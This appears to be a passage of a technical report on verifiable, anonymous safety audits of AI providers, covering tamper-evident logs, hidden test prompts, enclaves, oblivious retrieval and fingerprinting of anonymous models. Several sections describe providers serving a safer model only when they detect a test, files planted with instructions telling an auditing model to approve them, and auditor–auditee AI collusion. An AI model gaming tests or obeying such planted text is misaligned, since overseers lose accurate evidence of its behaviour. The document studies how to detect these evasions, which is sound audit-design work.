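A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of the certificates that vouch for websites' identities. Website owners can watch these logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in their name. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, called the root. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

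```
                  root
               /        \
          N1234          N567
         /     \        /    \
      N12      N34    N56     L7
      / \      / \    / \
    L1   L2  L3   L4 L5  L6
```

L4 is the hash of entry 4, N34 is the hash of L3 and L4 together, and so on. Before hashing, the log puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

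An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 4, it consists of L3, N12 and N567. The reader hashes entry 4 to get L4, combines it with L3 to get N34, combines that with N12 to get N1234, and combines that with N567 to get a root. If this root doesn't match the published one, the proof fails.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold. Since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384, a log of 12,000 entries needs at most 14 hashes per proof, or 448 bytes. A separate entry for the verdict on each answer would double the log but add only one hash to each proof.

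A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root, the hash of N12 and L3, when the log had three entries. Now the log has seven entries, and the operator sends L3, L4, N12 and N567. The reader recomputes the old root from N12 and L3, and the new root from all four hashes. Since the same N12 and L3 produce both roots, the first three entries can't have changed. With 12,000 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 15 hashes.

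The operator signs each new root together with the log's size and the time. The result is called a signed tree head, and the operator can't later deny having issued it.

The Certificate Transparency tree is nearly the same as the one in Crosby and Wallach's earlier *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They assume that nobody trusts the logger, who has to prove that old entries are still present and that the log agrees with its earlier versions. In their tests, the log added more than 1,750 events a second, so adding the audit's 12,000 entries would take about seven seconds. The audit could use existing software, such as the Trillian log that transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2025) describes a more general service that accepts many kinds of signed statement, although its examples come from software supply chains.

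An audit of this size doesn't need a tree, because all 12,000 tokens take up about 5 MB and any reader could download them. The tree is useful when someone has to prove one entry without disclosing the rest, such as a regulator presenting a single opening in court. Providers should still download everything, because asking for the proof of one token would reveal to the operator which token they cared about.

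### What goes into the log

| Entry | Who writes it | What it contains | Complaint it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Auditor, before sending any prompt | A commitment to all the tests and the scoring rules | The auditor wrote harder questions after seeing our answers |
| Token | Auditor | The group signature and tag | We never signed that |
| Answer hash | Auditor | A salted hash of the answer | Somebody edited our answer |
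| Verdict | Auditor | A commitment to the score, and the reason for leaving out any answer | The auditor changed our score after learning our name |
| Opening request | Auditor, before anyone decrypts | The tag, the answers complained of and the rule | The auditor added to the charges afterwards |
| Opening result | Openers | Their votes and, if they agreed, their partial decryptions with proofs | The openers named the wrong company |

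The test plan is a numbered list of 12,000 slots, one for each request, and each slot contains a prompt, a challenge and a salt. The auditor builds a separate Merkle tree over the slots and logs its 32-byte root. The auditor can later reveal any one slot with 14 hashes and keep the others secret. If all 12 providers should get the same 1,000 prompts, the auditor can check that each prompt appears once in each provider's set, so the relay can't send a favoured provider only the easy ones.

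*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents PeerBench, a prototype that handles test questions in a similar way. Contributors commit to a test and its scoring program before any model sees it. While the test is in use, reviewers see small random portions of it in a format they can't copy. Once the test is retired, the platform publishes the questions, the models' answers, the scoring logs and the reviews, so anyone can check them against the commitment. In the full design, contributors also put down collateral, which they lose if they submit malicious tests.

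Random sampling would work well in the audit. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts were unfair, a reviewer who read 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. A public source of randomness should pick the sample after the auditor has committed to the plan. Full publication is harder because some prompts about weapons may never be safe to release. An accredited reviewer may have to read those in private.

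Delayed publication also makes the questions unusable for later tests. Wohnig and colleagues discuss two schedules. Testing each model as soon as it arrives is convenient, but if a developer's earlier model took the same test, the questions may have leaked into the new model's training data. Testing every model at the same time on a fresh set is fairer but requires a steady supply of good questions. They favour the first schedule in their prototype. A quarterly audit fits the second, so the auditor would have to write 1,000 new prompts every three months. The paper argues for a design and doesn't test whether it reduces cheating. The commitment also wouldn't stop a question writer from secretly giving the test to a favoured developer.

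The entries also need an exact format, because two programs that arrange the same fields differently will compute different hashes. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) specifies a format for records of decisions that AI systems make or mediate. It puts each record into a standard layout, adds a label for its type and version, hashes it with SHA-256 and signs the hash. When an outside programmer implemented an earlier version, the rules turned out to allow several interpretations of which bytes to sign, and the existing checkers accepted only one.

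AIREP also has separate records for a decision, the instruction that follows, the action taken and its observed effect. The audit's log should likewise have separate entries for a request to open a signature and for the opening itself, since the openers may refuse the request.

All 54 commands in the release check for AIREP's latest version succeeded, and an independent verifier agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases. Abak attributes the one mismatch to an error in the expected result. These tests show that programs can agree on the format. Abak didn't measure speed or storage, and nobody has yet tested an independent record-writer and an independent verifier together on the same version.

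### What timing and order give away

A log that records exactly when each token arrived could identify the providers. Each provider answers about 11 test prompts a day, so a day-long outage would leave a gap in that provider's tokens, which readers could compare with the companies' public status pages. The order of the tokens can be just as revealing. If the relay always went through the providers alphabetically, every twelfth token would come from the same company, and its position in the cycle of twelve would show which one.

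The auditor can avoid most of this by adding tokens in weekly batches of about 920, in random order and under a single date. If a provider is down for a day, the relay can resend the missed prompts before the batch closes. Because the log shows only the week in which an answer arrived, the relay needs to keep the exact times in case of a dispute.

Opening requests are harder to disguise. If the auditor files a request two days after newspapers report a scandal at a company, readers will guess whom it concerns, even if the openers refuse it. The auditor could file all its requests on a fixed date after the quarter ends, although that delays action against a provider whose answers are dangerous now. The test plan and the verdicts reveal little, because the auditor can log each set at once.

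Answer hashes can reveal which company gave an answer. Many answers to dangerous prompts are stock refusals, and companies word them differently, so an outsider could hash each company's usual refusal and search the log for a match. The answer hash in the table needs a salt to guard against this kind of guessing, which Abak warns about. The provider's signature should also cover the salted hash, because otherwise the token would contain the unsalted one.

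The token entry can also be a salted hash. The auditor would then keep the tokens outside the log and give copies only to those who want to check how it sorted them. After the appeals, the auditor could delete its own copies without damaging the tree. The log itself would contain no encrypted names that a future quantum computer could decrypt.

### Finding missing entries

At the end of the quarter, every slot in the test plan should have either a token or an explanation. If one pile has only 940 tokens for its 1,000 slots, signed receipts can help show who lost the other 60 answers. Whenever one party hands over a prompt, an answer or a log entry, the recipient signs for it, so the last receipt shows how far the message got.

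| Last receipt for an empty slot | Who has to explain |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor, who can't show that it sent the prompt |
| The relay signed for the prompt | The relay or the provider |
| The provider signed for the prompt | The provider |
| The relay signed for the answer | The relay |
| The auditor signed for the answer | The auditor |
| The log operator signed for the token | The log operator |

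The provider puts its group signature and tag on its receipt, so the auditor can record an unanswered prompt under that tag without learning the provider's name.

Certificate Transparency logs already issue receipts. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. Anyone with the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence against it.

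The second row is the weak point, because a provider that refuses to sign looks the same as a relay that never delivered the prompt. Under AIREP, a report that someone sent an instruction doesn't count as proof that anyone received it, and the software marks absent evidence as missing, not as a failure. If a receipt is missing in the audit, the auditor should similarly try again, perhaps through a second relay, before blaming the provider.

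The provider also has to sign the receipt before it can read the prompt, or it could refuse to sign only for awkward prompts. The auditor could send the prompt encrypted and release the key after getting the receipt. If the provider claimed the key never arrived, the auditor could put the key in the log, where it would be useless to anyone without the encrypted prompt. As with the challenges, ordinary requests would have to follow the same procedure so that the provider couldn't identify the tests.

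The auditor should keep the slot numbers, and the provider should see only the random challenge. If each provider numbered its own answers, a missing number would reveal a lost answer, but a provider that numbered only its test answers would have to know which prompts were tests. If it numbered all its answers, the numbers would reveal how much business it does, and a pile whose numbers rose by 100 million a day could belong only to one of the largest companies.

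Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a stricter method. A language model examines a company's private files and answers an outsider's questions only with true, false, unsure or error. The model is meant to run in protected hardware that the company can't tamper with. For each request q_i that the model makes and each reply a_i from the company, both sides compute

H_i = Hash(H_(i−1) ‖ q_i ‖ a_i),

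and they attach a signature on the running hash to their messages. If either side drops or changes a message, the hashes stop matching. This exposes an omission during the conversation instead of at the end of the quarter. In the anonymous audit, however, it would tie all of a provider's test prompts into one conversation and so tell the provider which ones they were. Separate receipts fit the audit better.

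None of these methods can reveal an event that was never logged. For example, before committing to its plan, an auditor could buy an ordinary account with each company, find prompts that one of them handles badly, and fill the plan with those. The test would be unfair even though every slot had a token and every receipt was in order. Reviewers might notice if they read a sample of the prompts.

### Two versions of the same log

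A dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing the regulator one that includes the opening request and the public one that omits it. Each log has its own signed tree heads, and its inclusion and consistency proofs all check out. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem, called equivocation, unsolved. They write that users have to treat a log as a trusted third party because it can show clients inconsistent views.

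Two signed tree heads with the same size but different roots prove equivocation, but someone has to see both. The 12 providers, the auditor, the five openers and the regulator could easily publish the latest tree head they had seen every week, but they might stop after a few uneventful quarters.

Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Sigsum, a transparency log design, treats a tree head as valid only if enough witnesses have signed it. Each reader decides how many signatures to require and from which witnesses. In the audit, the providers might insist on a signature from a witness they had chosen.

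The more signatures readers require, the more witnesses the operator must corrupt to get two conflicting tree heads accepted. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two conflicting tree heads need six signatures between them, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness wouldn't, but the operator needs to corrupt only one. If readers require four signatures, the two tree heads need eight, and the operator has to corrupt at least three witnesses. The log can still continue with one witness offline, so four of five seems a better rule than three of five.

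The readers also have to rely on the same witnesses. If the regulator trusts one set and the providers trust another, the operator can show each set of witnesses a different log without corrupting any of them. AIREP's highest assurance class requires only one accepted witness, and Abak acknowledges that a dishonest witness could sign conflicting versions.

### False and incomplete entries

A log with honest witnesses can still contain false entries, because the witnesses check only that new entries are added without changing or removing earlier ones. They don't read the answers or judge the verdicts.

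A valid hash chain would preserve an audit's verdict whether or not it was right, and Rowstron's experiment shows that a verdict can be wrong. The system audited the published code of 21 computer science papers, with five questions for each, and took between 20 and 85 minutes per paper. When Rowstron paired the code with the wrong papers, the system correctly said in all 21 cases that the code didn't implement the paper. But a second AI tool with full access to the code disagreed with 11 of the 105 original verdicts. In one case, the system had called a codebase complete, but the second tool found that its source files were empty shells. The experiment only simulated the protected hardware, so it tested the model's judgement more than the security of the record.

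A company could also plant instructions in its files telling the auditing model to approve them. Rowstron's system can't reliably prevent this, but the planted text becomes part of the signed record, where investigators can find it later. This deters cheating only if someone eventually inspects the full record, which the company keeps private and the outsider can't decrypt without the company's help.

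*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that a record can be authentic and still cover less than readers assume. It cites a company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly its 8 MB limit. The hash of such a partial page is correct, but it doesn't verify the rest of the page. The paper proposes that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor excluded and why. In the anonymous audit, the auditor should record whether an answer reached its length limit, because a provider's model might write a harmless introduction before the limit and dangerous instructions after it.

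Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade evidence by the kind of tampering it can expose:

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | Any |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the provider or whoever runs the system |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log with outside witnesses | False records made before logging |
| 3 | Records made inside hardware that can prove which program it ran | A compromise of the hardware |

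The anonymous audit's log would score 2, while an unwitnessed chain that the provider kept itself, like the one in the Python library, would score only 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also model how often different audits would catch four kinds of fault. A regulator-appointed auditor with provider-controlled logs catches 86% of one kind and 100% of another, but never catches a rewritten log or secret coordination between the auditor's AI system and the one it audits. It misses these two because the model assumes that only tamper-evident records would show them. The other percentages also depend on values they chose, and they warn against reading any of the figures as real detection rates. Grade 3 improves on grade 2 only when they include records that were false from the start, which audits below grade 3 never catch. This fault matters for anonymous audits because a provider could give the auditor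 real, signed answers from a safer model than the one its customers use.

### When a blockchain would help

A blockchain is a log that many computers maintain under a common rule for agreeing on the next entry. The rule makes it difficult for one operator to show different versions to different readers. Witnesses already provide most of this protection, so an audit with 12 known companies and a regulator probably doesn't need a blockchain.

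A blockchain could help if the parties can't agree on witnesses. American and Chinese providers might reject each other's nominees, or one government might be able to pressure all the candidates. The operator could then publish the log's root on an existing blockchain once a week, which would take 13 roots, or 416 bytes, per quarter. A blockchain could also be convenient if the providers' deposits were already on it.

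Digital Bazaar, a software company that has drafted a specification for such logs, describes drawbacks to both central witnesses and blockchains. Central witnesses gain power over everyone who depends on them. Blockchains either use a lot of energy or give more influence to those with more capital, and they make some governments nervous. They also can't make a false verdict true or reveal a test that nobody logged. An audit that uses a blockchain should put only the roots there, because tokens would be practically impossible to delete.

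## Checking that the audited service is the one customers use

A token proves that one of the 12 providers signed an answer, but not which model wrote it. If the guilty provider in the example switched to a more cautious model whenever it recognised a test, its pile might contain five dangerous answers instead of 140, and the signatures, tags and log would all still be valid.

Customers can also get the wrong model for more ordinary reasons. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services, including a mid-2024 test of nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. In that test, the answers from 11 of 31 services followed a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had published. Some hosts save money by quantizing a model (storing its numbers less precisely), so such a difference doesn't prove that anyone meant to cheat an auditor.

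An auditor can try to make its tests look like ordinary requests so that the provider can't treat them differently. It can also ask the provider to prove which model it ran.

### How many hidden tests are enough

Suppose a provider cheats on a share q of all requests, for example by sending them to a worse model than the one it advertises. If the auditor sends k tests that the provider can't recognise, each one misses the cheating with probability 1 − q. The chance that at least one test runs into it is

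1 − (1 − q)^k.

This chance doesn't depend on the number of customers. With q = 1% and k = 300, it is about 95%. The example's 1,000 prompts would give the same chance against a provider that cheats on only 0.3% of requests.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance q of encountering the cheating. A provider that used the worse model for one day in the quarter would also be cheating on about 1% of requests. If the auditor sent all 300 tests in one randomly chosen week, the chance of catching this would be only one in 13. Sending three or four tests every day solves this, but it doesn't help if the provider cheats only certain customers or only on certain subjects.

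The auditor also has to detect the cheating when it tests a request the provider cheated on. If such tests detect it only 1% of the time, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests is as hard to catch as one that cheats on 0.1% and is detected in every such test. A 95% chance of catching either provider takes about 3,000 tests, a figure that *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses for its own audits.

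### Asking as an ordinary customer

A test sent from an auditor's account is easy to recognise. Liao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services*, designed a ticket system for customers who don't want the AI company to know who is asking, and an auditor could use it too:

1. The customer pays for a number of requests under its own name and makes up one random ticket for each.
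2. It disguises the tickets and gets the company's blind signature on each one. The signature also covers some agreed terms, such as the type of model and the maximum length of a request.
3. The customer removes the disguise and logs out. It later sends one ticket and its signature with each request.
4. The company checks the signature and a list of used tickets, and then answers.

Liao and colleagues show that a company able to match tickets to buyers could also break the blindness of the underlying signature. They standardise the terms because a customer with an unusual plan would be easy to pick out. They also suggest using Tor to hide network addresses.

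Tickets hide who is asking but not the questions, so a thousand questions about weapons would still stand out in most companies' traffic unless the auditor mixed them with ordinary ones. Many ordinary customers would also have to use tickets, because otherwise a ticket would be a sign of a test. In an anonymous audit, the auditor can't buy the tickets, since it would know which company it was paying. The relay could buy them instead, because it already knows which provider gives each answer.

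The group signatures cause a worse problem. Signing only the answers to tests would reveal which queries are tests. But if a provider signs every customer's answer, anyone can learn its tag, because customers know which company they are paying. An auditor could open an ordinary account with each of the 12 companies, buy one signed answer from each, and use the tags to tell which company produced each set of answers.

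Late signing might avoid both problems. Each provider would sign all its answers with its ordinary company key. At the end of the week, the relay would tell the provider which answers were tests and send a challenge for each, and the provider would make the tokens then. The relay would pass the answers and tokens to the auditor but keep the company signatures. A provider that refused to make a token for an embarrassing answer couldn't deny having given it, because the relay would hold its signature. The receipts for prompts would have to use the company key too. Late signing would also reduce the number of group signatures from one per customer answer to 1,000 per quarter. But the relay would hold proof of who wrote each answer, where before it had only network addresses. Nobody appears to have tested such an arrangement.

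### Sampling real traffic

Even well-disguised audit prompts are still questions the auditor made up. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a sealed audit, which samples real traffic instead. The auditor picks a random set of future requests, say 400, and publishes a commitment to the list before the first request arrives. The system answers everyone as usual. Afterwards an independent party judges the 400 outcomes, and the auditor opens the commitment.

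No information available to the system depends on whether a request is on the list, so the sampled requests fail as often, on average, as the others.

deVadoss calculated how badly a recognisable audit could go wrong. The audit is meant to certify that a system fails less than 5% of the time, and it passes a system with at most 11 failures in 400 cases. When the system recognises a test, it is 60% less likely to fail. The table gives the chance of passing a system that should not pass.

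| True failure rate | Sealed audit | System recognises half the tests | System recognises all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12.2% |

deVadoss calculated these results exactly for an invented system and tested no real model. The method requires that the provider not control the judging and that the system be unable to tell which cases will be judged. A provider could rewrite a bad answer after learning that it was in the sample, so it should publish a daily hash of its traffic beforehand.

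Sealed audits work poorly when the provider must stay anonymous. Many customers would object to the auditor reading their conversations, and the conversations may mention the product by name. Request numbers would also reveal the provider's size, as numbered answers would. Someone who already knows the companies' names would have to draw the sample and remove identifying details from it.

### Hiding the sample among announced tests

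A regulator can also announce an audit openly and hide only which answers it reads. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found.

In an oblivious audit, the provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider's model labels all of them, for example as loans to approve or refuse, and the provider commits to the labels. The auditor then reads a random subset by private information retrieval, which prevents the provider from learning which entries the auditor fetched.

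Suppose the labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the matching label and adds up the results, which this kind of encryption allows without decryption. The sum is an encrypted 1, the third label. The provider has done the same work on all four labels, so it can't tell which one the auditor wanted. Fetching one entry from a 128 MiB database took 28 milliseconds and used 290 KiB of data. For an 8 GiB database, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 MiB.

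Godinot and colleagues use the method to test fairness. The gap d is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and the provider passes if d is at most ε. If the provider knows which n cases the auditor will read, it has to change at least (d − ε)·n_min labels to pass, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes only two changes. If the provider doesn't know which cases count, it can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

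(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

labels, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the whole candidate set. With 2,000 candidates and a 95% chance of passing, that is 220 changes, or 11% of the labels instead of 0.5%. More changes give the auditor a better chance of catching one with a canary, a case whose correct label it already knows from elsewhere, such as the provider's public service.

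This probably overstates the protection, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, and a provider may need fewer. A provider that accepts a roughly even chance of passing could leave out the square root and change 10 labels, which is again 0.5%.

The experiments have a similar weakness. They cover seven combinations of dataset and protected group, using data on credit-card defaults, predictions of reoffending and hate speech. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% in the best case, and from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst, where the smaller group made up 8% of the data. But most of the improvement comes from setting the number of changes, in all seven, to what a provider would make to erase its whole gap, when erasing half would already give it about an even chance.

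Because a language model provider knows the whole candidate set, it can get around the method more simply by answering the entire set with the cautious model. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still adjust its outputs across the whole set. Canaries are also less useful with language models, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

The retrieval would work well with an anonymous provider. The relay could carry the encrypted queries, and one group signature on the commitment would cover every answer. But someone who knows the company's name would have to check the canaries against its public service.

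### Running the model in sealed hardware

An enclave is a part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and uses a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built in to sign a hash of the software running inside. Anyone relying on this signed hash, called an attestation, has to trust the manufacturer.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect an audit to the service that customers get. The provider can first compress its model in an enclave, which attests that the small version came from the large one. The provider then loads the model into a new enclave, and the auditor loads its tests. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result in a public log, with hashes of the model and the tests. Customers use the model in another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the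 audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

This shows more directly than hidden tests do that customers get the audited service, but only if the provider also serves customers from enclaves. The hash also has to cover any filters and standing instructions around the model, since those can make answers safer or more dangerous. Every update changes the hash, so a provider that updates its model monthly would need an audit every month.

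The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors inside an enclave. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 word pieces, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but that figure excludes the enclave. Including it, their prices give a factor of about 48.

Graphics processors with built-in enclaves slow models down far less. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with and without the enclave. With 64 requests at once, the model produced 2.9% less text per second inside the enclave. However, Guo and colleagues point out that only certain NVIDIA chips have enclaves, so companies using other hardware would have to rebuild their systems.

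As published, Attestable Audits would reveal the provider's identity, because a company's customers can see the hash of the model they use and anyone can look up that hash in the public log. An audit could instead give the enclave a private list of the hashes of the models used in all 12 companies' services. The enclave would check that the audited model was on the list and belonged to the same company as the token, then report only that the check succeeded. A neutral party should also host the enclaves, because each chip has its own key, and a chip known to be in one company's data centre would identify that company.

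### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. Everybody knew that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation nonprofit AVERI ran one test with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts.

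*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One side starts an enclave, in this case on an H100 in Google's cloud, and both sides check its attestation. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the scoring code. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve.

Each side would normally want to read the other's code first, in case it sends secrets out, but the code may be secret too. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that those parts call only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data anywhere; one, for example, adds two arrays of numbers.

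The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open functions would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Trask and colleagues say they will work on these weaknesses.

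The test also doesn't show which model customers use. Google supplied the weights, so AVERI still had to trust Google that the public service runs the same ones. Adding customer attestations, as in Attestable Audits, could fix that. Anonymity would be harder to add, because anyone who reviewed the provider's code would probably recognise whose it was. The code reviewers would have to be separate from the auditor and keep the provider's name secret.

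### Proving a small share of the answers

Guo and colleagues' system, IMMACULATE, requires proof of only a few answers, so customers' requests can run on ordinary hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the scores the model gave to possible next words. The auditor sends a request as an ordinary customer, waits for the answer, and only then reveals itself and demands proof.

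The provider reruns the committed model, forcing it to make the same word choices as before, and proves how far the new scores are from the ones it committed to earlier. An unforced rerun can't be checked by simply comparing the text, because tiny rounding differences can change one word and then everything after it. With Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the provider was honest. That share rose to 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and to 11% when it substituted the 8B model.

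Checking a single answer detected a substituted model at least 42% of the time, but detected a model reduced to 8-bit precision as little as 1.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 answers a day and rejecting a provider if four or more look wrong. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests would then fail on at least 30% of days, and would be very unlikely to pass every day for a month. An honest provider would almost never fail if the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, but Guo and colleagues had to extrapolate that rate from a few thousand answers.

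Saving and committing to the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. The proofs themselves took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answers, which is practical only because so few answers need one. According to the abstract, the method needs no trusted hardware, but in the experiments the proofs ran in an Intel enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the enclave but would take much more computation.

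Guo and colleagues also assume that a provider cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognise the auditor. The first assumption fits a host that secretly compresses its models. A provider trying to pass a safety audit may be willing to spend more, and could commit to its cautious model but use it only when it spotted a test. IMMACULATE would detect this only through tests that the provider failed to spot, so it still needs something like the tickets.

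If the provider is anonymous, the commitment raises the same problem as the model's hash, because a proof that refers to one company's published commitment identifies that company. The private list of 12 entries would work here too. The relay, not the auditor, would have to reveal that a request was a test and collect the proof.

### Tests without the provider's help

Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't use any of the cryptographic or hardware methods against a provider that refuses to take part. What remains is to study the answers. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of telling an original model from a quantized copy:

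| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text | About 50% correct, no better than guessing | Works only for larger differences, such as between model families |
| Ask the model what it is | At best, the name of the model family or developer | A hidden instruction can change the reply |
| Compare the distributions of many answers | Could detect some changes to a large model | Failed when only 20% of answers came from the copy |
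| Run a benchmark | 78.2% for Llama 3 70B, 77.8% for its copy | The provider may recognise the questions |
| Compare the probabilities of each word | The most sensitive method | The provider has to supply the probabilities |

Even an honest provider's output can look suspicious. When Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most likely word, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from copies they ran themselves in 100 attempts.

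Most of these methods compare the service with a trusted copy of the original model. Zhou and colleagues note that with a closed model, an auditor can only compare the service with its own past answers. This may show that the model has changed, but not whether it was the right one to begin with.

An anonymous audit can also compare answers, since it already has 1,000 signed ones from each provider. Somebody could send the same prompts to the provider's public service as an ordinary customer and test whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. This requires neither the weights nor the provider's help. It could expose a provider that used a much more cautious model for the audit, but probably not one that merely served customers a compressed version of the audited model. The relay, or a separate tester who knows the providers' names, would have to run the comparison and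 report only whether each set passed. However, the auditor could also buy answers from all 12 providers and look for the best match to each set, and a good match would reveal which provider produced it.

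## How a model's answers can reveal the provider

A group signature hides who signed an answer, but the auditor still has to read the answer, and some answers name the company. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote on pairs of answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) asked unreleased models there who they were and used the replies to trace 64 of them to 10 companies, while 14 others stayed unidentified. In an audit, the relay can delete answers like these, but a model's style and technical quirks are much harder to remove. This is the main objection to hiding the provider's name.

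### Identifying an anonymous model

In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Yisen Xi tries to identify models that companies release under codenames. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Users made about 300 attempts to get it to name itself, without a credible answer. Xi's method relies mostly on technical data about the model, not on its writing:

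- Stage 0 uses archived web pages to find the specifications the model had at launch, such as how much text it accepts at once.
- Stage 1 compares these with the platform's catalogue.
- Stage 2 tests whether the model cuts text into word pieces in the same way as a candidate.
- Stage 3 looks at behaviour, such as error messages, refusals and the handling of images.

Of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, 48 had the same input limit as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same output limit. Only one of the six also had the same reasoning settings and accepted the same kinds of input as Ox Alpha.

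Stage 2 uses the word-piece counts that platforms report for billing. A count includes any hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt. Suppose two services add s₁ and s₂ pieces, and both cut the prompt u into T(u) pieces. The difference between their counts is

(s₁ + T(u)) − (s₂ + T(u)) = s₁ − s₂,

which is the same for every prompt. Ox Alpha's count was always 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The test needs long prompts as well as short ones. An unrelated model also differed from Ox Alpha by 75 on short prompts, but by anything from 69 to 77 on the full set.

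Xi's measurements from 23 August pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and three days later Zhipu announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi hadn't predicted the Flash variant. Xi also hadn't published a hash of the prediction before the announcement, so readers have to trust the dates on the files. This is the only blind identification in the paper that went through all four stages, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

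Xi also checked ten codenamed models whose identities were already known. The launch specifications matched the official ones exactly in seven cases, differed by about 0.1% in two, and matched partly in one. These cases show that platform pages are usually accurate, but they don't test identification, because most of the pages had already revealed the model's identity.

In other cases Xi declined to name a model. Aurora's input limit was too common to be informative. For Big Pickle, the specifications suggested one of two GLM models, but the platform gave no usable word-piece counts, so Xi stopped before Stage 2. This is encouraging for an anonymous audit because the relay can withhold the same data, although it can't withhold the text of the answers.

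### What the text gives away

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five companies' chat models. Given a single new answer, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal is in word choice, since a classifier trained on answers with their words in random order was still right 88.9% of the time.

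An auditor who chooses the questions can identify a model with fewer examples. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy from eight questions, and with about 90% from three. Their questions include harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently. They also reached about 90% with 30 ordinary prompts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports over 95% accuracy for most models in distinguishing one model's answers from those of other models, using little more than word counts. Dangerous requests were among the most revealing prompts, so a safety audit would already include some of the best questions for identifying a model.

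In the same paper's simulations of Chatbot Arena, an attacker who could recognise a model needed about 3,100 votes to move it from fifth place to first. An audit is easier to corrupt because one auditor gives all the scores. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) studies a judge who wants to favour one model and sees its answer next to a rival's. Its detector picked out the favoured model's answer 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the question set, compared with 50% for guessing.

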